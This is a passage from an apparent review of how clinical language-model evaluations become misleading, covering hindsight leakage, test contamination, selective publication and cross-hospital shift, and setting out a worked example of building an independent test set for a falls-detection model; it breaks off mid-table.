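Leakage is harder to find in free text than in codes. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, looked for it in tests that ask a model to diagnose patients from MIMIC-IV. Such tests usually take the patient's story from the discharge summary, which was written by someone who already knew the diagnosis. They prepared several versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases. One contained only what the structured record held at arrival, including the main complaint, vital signs and past medical history. Another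 was a short summary of the kind benchmark builders ask a language model to write, and a third was the history section of the discharge summary. Four open models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4) then chose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| Text the models read | Correct diagnosis, average of four models |
|---|---|
| Record at arrival | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

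These are small models, far behind the best available in late 2026, so the gaps between their scores matter more than the scores themselves. Deleting the names of diagnoses, the obvious remedy, did not change the gaps, because the remaining words still pointed to the answer. "Melena", for example, means black stools and suggests bleeding in the gut. A doctor writing at discharge knows which of the patient's complaints turned out to matter and tends to record those.

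Zhu and colleagues rightly call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the bedside, so the arrival version lacks information a doctor could have learned by asking. Some of the extra 14 to 20 points therefore comes from a better patient history. The gap also shrank under a differently worded prompt, to 10 points for the summaries with one of the models. It persisted in 1,091 other patients, at 11 and 18 points.

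For agents that could order tests before answering, the summary raised scores by 7 points on average and the discharge history raised them by about 12, but the ranking of the six agents barely changed. A leaky test may therefore still help a hospital choose between two models, even though it gives a poor estimate of how often either will be right.

Benchmark builders had mostly been guarding against a different error. When an agent orders a test that the real patient never had, many benchmarks have a second model invent the result, and the builders worry that if this model knows the diagnosis, the result will reveal it. In these experiments, telling the second model the diagnosis made the invented laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing.

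Doctors also write down plans. A progress note may say that the patient should go home tomorrow, and a model that predicts discharge can use that statement. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) and *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) both treat such cues as a form of temporal leakage and point out that filters based on timestamps or word lists miss the indirect ones.

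If a note recording a doctor's decision existed at the moment of prediction, calling it leakage stretches the term. The model will see notes like it in use, so the score is a fair forecast of its performance. However, the model's prediction repeats what doctors have already decided. If the doctor wrote the note after the moment of prediction, the score is too high. The notes can look identical in both cases, so a developer can tell which case applies only by knowing when the text entered the record.

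The usual remedy is to rebuild the record as it stood at the time of the prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing whatever was visible when the query ran. Ramadan and colleagues advise relying on the time at which the system stored each item, because other dates mislead. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as present on admission, but they add the mark after the stay, once the diagnoses have been coded.

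### Test material in the training text

A general-purpose model's training data may include the test set. This contamination raises the score for reasons that can't apply to future patients, whose notes haven't been written yet.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways test material gets into training text. A benchmark's files may be copied directly, or the questions may appear in blog posts, teaching materials, or practice sets for fine-tuning. Developers may also include test material deliberately to rank high on a leaderboard. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), gated benchmarks can also get in indirectly, for instance when one model learns from another's output.

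The most direct check is to search the training text for the test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool for exact searches of very large text collections. In most of the contaminated items it found, the question and its answer both appeared word for word. The method gives false matches when the question is very short, and it misses paraphrases. Its main limitation is that it needs the training text, which the companies behind the leading models seldom release.

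Without the training text, a tester can only examine the model's behaviour. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, gave each model part of every test item and asked five times for the next five tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A model that can continue a note exactly has probably seen it. The signs were weak for most datasets, with exceptions where developers had trained a model on the data. For example, Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, showed signs of having seen a 2018 set of clinical texts about medications and their side effects, from a research competition called n2c2.

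*MedFact* (2025) ran a similar test on Chinese medical texts. It prompted models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the first half of each text and compared the continuation with the real second half. The overlap was negligible, which the paper took as a strong sign that the models had never seen the texts. That conclusion is too confident, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Substantial overlap is good evidence of contamination, but its absence is only mildly reassuring. Even substantial overlap doesn't show how many points the contamination added.

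Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to estimate the size of the effect. They tested 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna, on public medical exam questions, which are much more likely than hospital notes to have appeared in training data. For three of the four question sets, they also showed the models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. Match rates ranged from 9% for the weakest model to 27% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

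The models that reconstructed the most questions also answered most accurately, with a correlation of 0.87. Contamination could explain that pattern, but it could equally be that better models are better at guessing a question from its answers, and the paper says that the correlation can't decide between the two. Its comparison within each model is more useful. On average, a model's accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions it could reconstruct. If a model reconstructs a quarter of the questions, and the whole 7.4 points comes from memory, its overall score is about 1.9 points too high.

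This could be an overestimate, since easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. It could also be an underestimate, because a model may remember the answer to a question that it can't reproduce. Either way, it is small compared with the drop in mean accuracy from 82% to 51% after removing the answer choices in the same experiments.

Developers have mostly tried contamination detection methods on exam questions and public text such as web pages, which look very different from clinical notes. The full title of *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) lists distribution shift and scale as failure modes of these methods. Unless a hospital once sent its private notes to the vendor, the risk of contamination is lower for them because they were never on the web.

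### Results that never appear

Selective publication can inflate published scores even when every test is run correctly. Suppose many teams each test a model that is truly 80% accurate, and only those that measure 85% or more publish. If each team uses 30 notes, about a quarter of them will reach 85% by luck, and their papers will report 89% on average. With 200 notes each, only about 4% of teams will reach 85%, and their papers will report about 86% on average. Small studies are common in this field, as the count by Chen and colleagues showed.

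Reporting only successful tests is harder to document than the other errors, because unpublished tests leave few traces. The hindsight study is an unusually open record of what a paper could have left out. Zhu and colleagues wrote down the hypothesis, the measure and the rule for success before each main test. The first six tests all failed. Later exploration produced the finding about the patients' stories, and they then registered a seventh test, which confirmed it. A paper that reported only the seventh test would have shown a single successful prediction.

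In one of the failed tests, the result depended on the choice of measure. On the measure the researchers had registered, the benchmark summaries gave no advantage over the patient's main complaint. On plain accuracy, they gave an advantage of 13.4 points. The registered measure compared raw probabilities from two differently calibrated models, which was a poor choice, but the researchers still reported the test as failed. They registered the protocol only internally, so readers have to trust its timestamps.

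### What a clean split settles

Developers can avoid many of these errors without data from a second hospital. If they make all their choices before testing, keep each patient's records in either the training set or the test set, not both, and use the test set only once, the score is an unbiased estimate of performance on patients like those sampled.

*Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* describes a model used to check which patients might qualify for an Alzheimer's drug. The team adjusted the prompts and rules on 97 consultation reports, then tested the finished system on 99 later reports from different patients. They did not open the second set until everything was final, and they changed nothing afterwards.

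An unbiased score can still be imprecise. If a system is right on 90% of 99 reports, the 95% confidence interval extends about six points on either side. The social science tutorial suggests spending 10% to 20% of the labelled data on exploring prompts, 40% to 60% on choosing between them and 20% to 30% on the final test. With 200 labelled notes, this leaves 40 to 60 for the test, and a standard error of five or six points at 80% accuracy. That is about as large as the winner's curse that a separate test set is meant to remove. The separate test set is still better, because its error can go in either direction and the team can state the likely size, but a hospital with 200 labelled notes needs more.

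A clean split also doesn't prevent errors from late information or contamination. The diagnosis codes gave an AUC of 0.97 on a split that put no patient in both sets and tested on later records. A model that learned the test notes before the hospital downloaded it will do well on them however carefully the hospital splits its files. Developers have to check for these two errors separately, by tracing when each input became available and finding out where the test text has appeared before.

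The phrase "patients like those sampled" also excludes any notes the team dropped and, after a random split, everyone who arrives later. For example, a readmission model trained on New York hospital notes scored higher on a random split than on later patients. The hospital will use the model on later patients, so it should base its plans on the lower score.

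## Differences between hospitals that an in-house test cannot show

An in-house score that is accurate for one hospital's patients can still be far too high for another hospital, where the patients are different and the staff write differently.

### Case mix and prevalence

Suppose a model flags 90% of the notes that record a condition and 10% of those that don't. Developers often test on equal numbers of both kinds so that they have enough positive cases. Among 1,000 such notes, the model flags 450 of the 500 that record the condition and 50 of the other 500, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. At a hospital where only 5% of notes record the condition, the same model with the same error rates flags 45 of the 50 positive notes in every 1,000 and 95 of the other 950. Recall is still 0.90, but precision falls to 0.32 (45 ÷ 140) and F1 to 0.47.

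A hospital can calculate this drop in precision before it buys the model. Precision is *sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *s* is sensitivity (recall), *c* is specificity (the share of notes without the condition that the model does not flag) and *p* is the share of notes that record the condition. The vendor should know *s* and *c*, and the hospital can estimate *p* by reading a sample of its own notes.

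The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across hospitals, but they often change because hospitals also differ in how sick their patients are. A specialist centre sees advanced disease, which notes describe at length, while a community hospital sees more mild and doubtful cases, which are harder for any reader to classify.

The AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does depend on how much patients differ from one another. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a risk model whose weights were equally correct for the original and new patients. When the new patients had three-quarters of the original spread in the predictor, the median AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, because similar patients are harder to rank.

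In practice, prevalence and case mix usually change together. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* (2019) evaluated conventional models trained at Stanford to predict which laboratory results would be normal. For albumin, a blood protein, the AUC was 0.92 at Stanford and 0.73 at the University of Michigan. Normal results made up 16% of albumin tests at Stanford and 57% at Michigan. The researchers attribute the drop in AUC to differences between the two populations, which is plausible, but a change in prevalence can't lower an AUC by itself. The kinds of patients tested, or the way their records relate to the result, must have differed too.

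### Length, order and wording of notes

Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B Instruct on 1,999 reports of PET-CT scans from lung cancer patients. The model copies out sentences that mention findings unrelated to the cancer that need action, such as a swollen abdominal artery. The in-house reports came from King's College London and Guy's and St Thomas' PET Centre, and the outside reports came from the Royal Free Hospital, also in London.

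| | In-house test set | Outside test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 250 | 460 |
| Reports with an actionable finding | 104 (42%) | 286 (62%) |
| Average length in tokens | 406 | 570 |
| Relevant sentences per report | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| F1 for whole reports | 0.917 | 0.79 |
| F1 for single sentences | 0.754 | 0.522 |

The higher share of positive reports explains almost none of this drop. The whole-report F1 is the average of the F1 scores for reports with and without a finding, and it would have been about 0.91 if the model had kept its in-house error rates at the Royal Free. The average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on prevalence, also fell, from 0.916 to 0.815. The model was worse at reading the Royal Free's reports, and in particular it produced more false positives.

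The in-house reports put the most important findings first, while the Royal Free's go through the body from head to legs, which probably makes them longer. Barlow and colleagues suspect that both length and order contributed, but they could not test the two separately.

Some of the drop in performance on single sentences may come from the scoring. If a report mentions a kidney nodule twice and the model copies out only one of the sentences, the automatic scorer counts a miss, although a doctor would lose no information. The Royal Free's reports contain nearly twice as many relevant sentences, so this kind of error probably has more chances to occur there.

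Smaller differences in wording can also cause errors. In a 2022 competition, teams extracted facts about alcohol, drugs, tobacco, work and housing from the social-history sections of notes. *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) describes the errors models made when they were trained on notes from Boston (from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV) and tested on notes from the University of Washington. The Washington notes included blank templates, such as "Tobacco use: _ Alcohol: _", and the models reported substance use that nobody had recorded. They also missed patients whom the Washington notes described as "undomiciled" or as staying at a named local shelter, where the Boston notes would have said "homeless". These models are now several generations old, and a current general-purpose model would probably understand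 "undomiciled", but it may not recognise every local shelter by name.

A model's score doesn't always drop much at a hospital whose notes are different. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* describes a fine-tuned model for heart scan reports. At an outside site, the reports' summaries were about a third shorter and most conditions were rarer, yet scores were only slightly lower than in-house, with an average F1 of 0.78 for detecting conditions. Dai, Li and colleagues (*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, 2026) fine-tuned BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, to assign diagnosis codes at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. They report consistent performance at a second hospital, in Taitung, where far fewer discharge summaries contained operation notes or pathology reports. Both hospitals use the same standard for dividing documents into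 sections, which may have helped.

### Cues that work only locally

A model can get the right answer by relying on a word that merely tends to appear with it. If that link holds in the training notes, it also holds in the in-house test notes, so relying on the word raises the score.

*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for self-harm in the short notes nurses write when patients reach the emergency department. It is a conventional classifier that weighs 1,931 words and phrases, so researchers can see what it relies on. One is "ecatt", the abbreviation for a crisis assessment team. The Royal Melbourne Hospital, where the developers trained the program, has an emergency mental health team, but the regional hospital where they tested it doesn't, so the word is probably less useful there.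 Rozova and colleagues did not measure how much this word mattered.

Language models can pick up such cues in their general training. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked several models whether patients used drugs, based on social-history sections from MIMIC. Among patients whose notes recorded no drug use, Llama-3.1-70B, working from instructions alone, reported it for 66% of those who drank alcohol and 29% of the others. The rates were 61% for smokers and 30% for the rest.

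The researchers deleted mentions of alcohol from the notes to test whether those mentions caused the errors. The error rate among drinkers fell from 66% to 55%. This is evidence of a causal effect, but the drop accounts for less than a third of the 37-point gap. The rest must come from something else in these patients' notes.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the rate among drinkers to 48%, and prompting the model to reason step by step reduced it to 34%. Llama-3.1-8B made the error for 73% of drinkers before fine-tuning on MIMIC notes and 32% afterwards. All these rates were still well above those for patients who didn't drink.

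These errors occur on the Boston notes, so an in-house test could reveal them, but only if someone scores drinkers and non-drinkers separately. The overall score depends on how many patients drink. At Llama-3.1-70B's original error rates, if half of a hospital's patients without drug use drink, the model would falsely report drug use for about 48% of the patients without drug use. If one in ten drinks, it would do so for about 33%. Sakib and colleagues used notes from one source, so they could not check whether the error rates change between hospitals.

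They also found that the model wrongly reported drug use more often for men. Among patients who drank, Llama-3.1-70B made the error for 71% of men and 54% of women. Among patients who didn't, the rates were nearly equal, at 28% and 29%. The paper describes higher rates for men as a persistent pattern, but it also reports that Qwen-72B made the error more often for women who drank (68%) than for men who drank (61%). The percentages correspond to 104 men and 41 women, so Llama's 17-point gap is only about two standard errors. If the gap is real, a veterans' hospital, where most patients are men, would get worse results than the in-house test suggested.

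### Labels and the people who write them

Hospitals can disagree about what counts as a correct answer, as in the dispute over Epic's billing codes for sepsis. Specialists can disagree even when they share written guidelines. Under Barlow and colleagues' guidelines, severe emphysema (lung damage common in smokers) was an actionable finding, but mild or moderate emphysema was not. One physician labelled the in-house reports, and that physician and a colleague labelled the outside ones. Before they settled their differences, their agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model had learned only from the first physician's labels, so some of its errors on the outside reports may be cases where the colleague's view prevailed.

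Labellers also differ in how much text they mark. One may mark "severe chest pain" as the problem and another only "chest pain". Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, scored GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a public set of sample medical transcripts without tuning. Its F1 was 0.60 when phrases had to match the labels exactly and 0.83 when an overlap was enough, so much of its apparent error was in where phrases began and ended. Fine-tuning teaches a model its labellers' habits, which raises its exact-match score in-house but may lower it at hospitals whose labellers mark phrases differently. Reporting both scores shows how much of a drop between hospitals comes from this difference in marking.

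Having one team label both sets is the best protection against differences in labelling. Rozova and colleagues did this with the self-harm notes, using the same definitions at both hospitals, so labelling is unlikely to explain the drop in performance they found. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, which sorts patients' online questions in China, applied the same eight categories on two platforms. Agreement between its labellers on the second platform was 0.88.

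### Changes in practice, coding and software

A random split can't show how a model would perform after a hospital changes its practice. Barlow and colleagues note that a hospital might change its reporting protocol. If the home hospital switched to reports that run from head to legs, the model's scores there might drop towards those at the Royal Free.

A coding model can become obsolete when hospitals change coding systems. US hospitals coded diagnoses in ICD-9 during the years MIMIC-III covers, 2001 to 2012, but have since moved to ICD-10. According to Dai and colleagues, most datasets used to train coding models still contain only ICD-9 codes. A model trained on them could score well on its own test set but still produce codes that hospitals no longer use.

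A model can also change the clinical practice it learned from. According to the laboratory study, a program that discourages unnecessary tests will change which tests doctors order, and past orders are among the program's most useful inputs.

Performance sometimes changes little on new data. Rozova and colleagues trained their program on Melbourne notes from 2012 to 2017 and tested it on 329,655 notes from the next four years. Their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), averages precision over all levels of recall and suits rare conditions. PR AUC stayed at 0.84, although recall fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Quarterly results showed a small dip in precision in mid-2019 and one in recall around the start of the pandemic.

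The program's precision was less steady at the regional hospital, where it fell in early 2017 and recovered in early 2019. In about April 2019 the hospital introduced a new record system, and the vocabulary of its notes suddenly became more like Melbourne's. This may have helped the recovery, though precision seems to have started rising slightly earlier. A single precision figure for all ten years would hide these changes.

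### Telling a harder test from a failed transfer

When a model scores lower at a new hospital, the new notes may be harder for any model, or the model may have learned things that don't apply there. The hospital can tell these apart by tuning the same kind of model on its own notes and testing both versions on the same local patients, none of whom appear in either training set. The test is harder if the local version does no better, but the imported model has failed to transfer if the local version does much better.

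The total drop has two parts. If H is the score at home, I is the imported model's score at the new hospital, and L is the locally tuned model's score there, then H − I = (H − L) + (L − I). H − L is the part due to a harder test, and L − I is the part lost in transfer. The table applies this to four cases. Two are outside datasets from Nieboer and colleagues, who trained a simple model to predict death within six months of a head injury and tested it on 14 other studies. A negative number in the fifth column means that the new test was easier.

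| Case | Home (H) | Imported (I) | Local (L) | Harder test (H − L) | Failed transfer (L − I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm notes, PR AUC (Rozova and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Social history, F1 (Lybarger and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Head injury, SLIN study, AUC (Nieboer and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Head injury, HIT I study, AUC (Nieboer and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

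In the SLIN study, the imported model lost three points, but a model refitted on SLIN's own patients did no better, so the drop gave no reason to change the imported model. The HIT I result is more worrying. The imported model scored 0.72, slightly above its score on its development data, but the HIT I patients were easier to rank, and a refitted model reached 0.79. An ordinary external validation would have missed this shortfall.

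The self-harm model failed to transfer, but the ordinary AUC did not show this because it was 0.99 at both hospitals. Rozova and colleagues found that the regional hospital's notes mentioned taking medication more often, which suggests that more patients there had poisoned rather than cut themselves. The comparison between the local and imported models isn't exact, because the local model's 0.85 comes from notes from 2012 to 2017 and the imported model's 0.78 from notes from 2012 to 2021.

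The social-history row overstates the failure. The organisers had picked about 1,400 of the 2,010 notes used to test the imported models to favour patients with problems such as homelessness or the use of several drugs. The model with local training data was tested on a random sample of other notes. On the 259 randomly chosen notes among the 2,010, the leading teams' scores were only 4 to 7 points below their Boston scores, depending on the type of information. About half of the 13-point drop therefore came from harder notes.

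Li and colleagues tested differently trained models on the same MIMIC notes, so differences in their scores come from the training. Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 0.86 for finding relations between medical terms after training on both MIMIC and the sample transcripts. Models trained on only one of these sources averaged 0.65. That average includes the model trained on MIMIC itself, so the model trained only on the transcripts probably scored lower.

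A locally tuned model is a fair benchmark only if it was tuned on enough local data. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, tuned models to predict readmission using notes from either New York or Boston, and tested them in Boston. For Lang1-1B, which they had pretrained on New York hospital notes, tuning on Boston data was better by 1.2 points of AUC. For Llama-3.2-1B, tuning on New York data was better by 2.5 points, probably because New York supplied more labelled examples. A Boston team that used the Boston-tuned Llama as its benchmark would wrongly conclude that no performance had been lost in transfer.

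Labelling enough data can take a lot of work. Rozova and colleagues needed all six years of the regional hospital's notes from 2012 to 2017 to match the Melbourne score. They estimated that the labelling would take 6,320 hours, but that seems too high. At their own rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, the six years of about 190,000 notes would take at most 3,800 hours. Their estimate fits all ten years of notes.

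An easier check is to run a simple model at both hospitals and see whether its score changes too. In the laboratory study, the Stanford model for predicting normal sodium results scored 0.87 at Stanford and 0.91 at Michigan. A basic comparison model rose from 0.79 to 0.87, so Michigan's sodium results were easier to predict, and the Stanford model's higher score there overstates how well it transferred. Its lead over the basic model shrank from 0.08 to 0.04. For notes, an untuned general-purpose model could serve as the simple model, although it may have its own difficulties with one hospital's style.

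Testing between hospitals in both directions also helps, because the result can depend on which hospital built the model. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (2025) trained a regression model on notes, codes and medications at each of two Boston hospitals and tested it at the other. The model from Beth Israel Deaconess did about as well at Massachusetts General as in within-hospital tests, but the model from Massachusetts General did significantly worse at Beth Israel Deaconess.

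Another approach is to score a model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it, on the development patients. It rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so the size of its error shows how unusual each outside patient is. If the prediction model does well on familiar patients and badly on the others, the difference between the populations is the likely problem. If it does badly even on familiar patients, the model may be flawed, or the same findings may lead to different outcomes at the new hospital. The researchers tried this on models that predict death after a heart valve procedure. In some settings the overall score was poor even though the model worked as well as in-house for one group of patients, and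 in others the overall score was acceptable even though the model worked less well than in-house for one group.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly splits a drop in performance into three parts: more of the hard cases already seen in training, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training. Its tests used tables and images, and the Dutch heart study used tables. To do the same with clinical notes, researchers would first have to decide what makes two notes similar, since patients with the same illness can have very different notes.

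### Which test exposes which cause

The table lists the causes of misleading scores and the kind of independence a test set needs to reveal each one. Some causes, such as leakage and repeated testing, are errors within a single hospital.

| Cause | Kind of independence that exposes it | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Developers kept the best of many prompts or models | Notes: records that played no part in the choice | Notes from the same hospital are enough |
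| The same patients in training and test data | Patients: people with no notes in the training data | Shared templates can remain |
| Text written after the moment of prediction | Time: patients whom the model scores as they arrive | Past records from another hospital may contain the same late text |
| Test material in the training text | Time or closed data: notes written after training ended, or never released | Published questions and answers can leak even if the notes don't |
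| Unpublished failures | Evaluator: an outsider who promises beforehand to publish | A promise made after the results are known is worth little |
| Different prevalence or case mix | Site: a hospital with different kinds of patients | A lower score may only mean a harder test |
| Different length, order or wording of notes | Site and record system | A hospital with the same templates may hide the problem |
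| Cues that work only locally | Site: a hospital where the cue and the condition are less closely linked | Scoring subgroups separately can reveal some cues at home |
| Different label definitions | Labellers: people other than those who labelled the training data | Without a shared definition, nobody can tell a wrong answer from a disagreement |
| Changes in practice, coding or software | Time: patients from later years | One later period may miss the next change |

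## How an independent test set of clinical records is built and guarded

Building a test set that can expose these errors is mostly ordinary clinical research, in which researchers choose patients, define the condition, label the notes and count the errors. Language models require a few more steps because companies keep updating them and because the test notes may have been in their training data.

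In a hypothetical example, a company has built a model that reads emergency department notes and flags those that record a fall. A hospital in another city, which uses a different record system and has never given the company any data, agrees to test it. About 5% of the hospital's notes record a fall.

### Choosing the notes

The hospital starts by writing down what the model is for. Suppose the model will give a falls nurse a list each morning of adults who went home from the emergency department the day before and whose notes record a fall, so the nurse can phone them. The test therefore needs notes about adults who went home, not about children or admitted patients. If the model misses a fall, the patient doesn't get a call, while a false flag takes the nurse a minute to read, so recall matters more than precision. The hospital can then set a pass mark, such as a recall of 85% with at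 least half of the flags correct. McKinney and colleagues recommend fixing the objective and the measures in a protocol before the study starts.

The hospital then draws notes at random from a whole year or takes consecutive notes. A random sample is safer here, because consecutive notes from an icy January would contain too many falls. The hospital takes one note per patient, since several notes about the same person add less information than the same number about different people.

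Excluding notes from the sample, even very short, garbled or ambiguous ones, is sound only if the model won't meet such notes in use. Jiang and colleagues built ReMedE, a benchmark of prediction tasks from New York University's hospitals. They left rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative care notes out of the readmission task because they wanted to predict acute returns to hospital. This exclusion follows from the question. They also filtered out notes of fewer than ten words. That filter would be a mistake for the falls model, because "tripped on rug, wrist sore, home" has only six words and is the kind of note the nurse needs the model to catch.

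### Freezing and de-identifying the text

The falls model will run when a patient goes home, so the test must use each note as it stood then. If a radiologist spots a hip fracture the next morning and someone adds "fracture after fall" to a note that had mentioned only hip pain, the hospital should leave the addition out of the test set.

Testing a model only on notes that existed when a decision was made is easy for a hospital that keeps every version of a note, but hard for researchers who work with a public extract. In their own records, Jiang and colleagues used admission notes to predict death and length of stay, and discharge notes to predict readmission. For comparison, they built a test from MIMIC-III, the older of the Boston datasets. It has no label for admission notes, so they searched the descriptions for the word "admission" and kept notes written up to 120 hours after the patient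 arrived. A note from the fourth day may describe how the patient responded to treatment, so deaths are probably easier to predict from it than from a note written on arrival.

Hospitals de-identify notes before sharing them by removing names, dates and other details that could identify a patient. Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* that de-identification software has improved but still leaves some risk, and that models trained on de-identified notes can leak their text.

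De-identification also changes the test. MIMIC-IV masks names, shifts dates and leaves out the social history, as Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) found when they converted some of its charts for *Synthetic Hospital*, a benchmark of artificial patients. A model that extracts smoking and drinking habits from the social history therefore can't be properly tested on MIMIC-IV. Masks can also hide errors, such as a model flagging every note about a patient whose surname is Falls. The hospital in the example avoids these problems by running the model on the original notes on its own computers, where its staff may already read them.

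### Writing the codebook

Nurses can't label notes consistently until somebody has decided what counts as a fall. The codebook lists these decisions with examples.

| Wording in the note | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Found on floor by daughter" | Fall | Nobody saw the fall, but nothing else explains it |
| "High falls risk, uses frame" | No fall | A risk is not an event |
| "Fell from ladder in 2019, old shoulder injury" | No fall | The nurse wants to phone people who fell recently |
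| "Denies any fall" | No fall | The note rules it out |
| "Collapsed at bus stop, brief loss of consciousness" | Fall | The hospital's falls clinic sees such patients |

A different hospital could reasonably label the last row the other way, and the company may have done so in its training data. The hospital running the test should therefore first compare its codebook with the company's and report any difference.

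For harder conditions, the codebook can change a model's score by several points. Gan and colleagues extracted seizure frequency from epilepsy clinic letters. Doctors describe seizures as rates, ranges, clusters or seizure-free periods, and often count from "since I last saw the patient". The researchers converted each description to seizures per month, so one a year became 0.083. They grouped letters that gave no clear time frame with those that didn't mention seizures, and put letters that explicitly recorded no seizures in a separate category. On the same 300 real letters, one representative model's F1 was 0.788 with fine categories and 0.847 with broader ones. The six-point difference came entirely from the choice of categories.

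The nurses should practise on about 100 notes that will not be in the test set, compare their labels and revise the codebook where they disagreed.

### Labelling and settling disagreements

Two nurses then label every test note separately, without seeing what the model said. Suppose that in 1,000 notes each finds 50 falls, but only 40 of these are the same notes. They disagree on 20 notes and agree on 98%. That sounds excellent, but two nurses who each marked a random 5% of the notes would agree on 90.5% of them (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

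κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.79

A kappa of 0.79 is respectable, but a model that reproduced the first nurse's labels exactly would have a recall and a precision of only 0.80 against the second nurse's. The nurses' disagreement would limit any model's score.

A third clinician (an adjudicator) should therefore decide the 20 disputed notes. The team should also keep both original sets of labels so that readers can compare the model's errors with the nurses' own. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Rwandan study of how to grade medical answers, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had pairs of clinicians score answers separately and then discuss large differences with a supervisor. They didn't record which scores changed, so they can't say how far the clinicians disagreed at first. They also dropped 18 of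 524 cases on which the clinicians never agreed. That is only 3%, but dropping disputed cases makes a test easier, and the falls model will have to handle such notes in use.

Labelling takes the most time. The Australian self-harm researchers allowed up to 20 hours per 1,000 short emergency notes. At that maximum, each nurse would need about 56 hours to label 2,780 notes, the number calculated next.

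### How many notes

The hospital expects the model to catch about 90% of falls and wants to know the true figure to within five points either way. With a 95% confidence interval, the number of notes that record a fall has to be

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138.3

where *p* is the expected recall and *d* is the margin of error. Rounding up gives 139. Only 5% of notes record a fall, so the hospital needs about 139 ÷ 0.05 = 2,780 random notes. Notes without a fall don't help to measure recall at all.

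The 2,780 notes are a minimum, because a random sample of that size contains 139 falls on average and about half of such samples contain fewer. The hospital would need about 3,200 notes to be 95% sure of getting at least 139 falls. If the model caught only 80% of falls, the same margin of error would require 246 positive notes, or 4,920 notes in all.

The other measures take little extra work. With 2,641 notes that record no fall, the hospital can estimate the model's false positive rate to within about half a percentage point. If that rate is 2%, the model flags about 125 real falls and 53 notes that record no fall, which gives a precision of 0.70, give or take 0.07.

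Comparing two models takes many more notes. Suppose one catches 90% of falls and the other 85%, and they disagree on 15% of the falls. A standard formula for paired results gives about 470 positive notes, or 9,400 randomly chosen ones, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. McKinney and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size before the study and running both models on the same cases. A hospital that compares two products on 300 notes usually can't tell which is better unless one is much worse.

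### Adding positive notes

Reading 2,780 notes to find 139 falls is tedious, so teams often enrich the sample by including more positive notes than random sampling would. The hospital might search a year's 50,000 notes for words such as "fell", "fall" and "tripped", then label one in ten of the notes that contain such a word and one in fifty of the others.

| | Notes with a search word | Other notes |
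|---|---|---|
| Notes in the year | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Notes labelled | 500 | 900 |
| Notes that each labelled note represents | 10 | 50 |
| Falls among the labelled notes | 200 | 10 |
| Falls that the model flags | 190 | 6 |
| Notes without a fall that the model flags | 30 | 9 |

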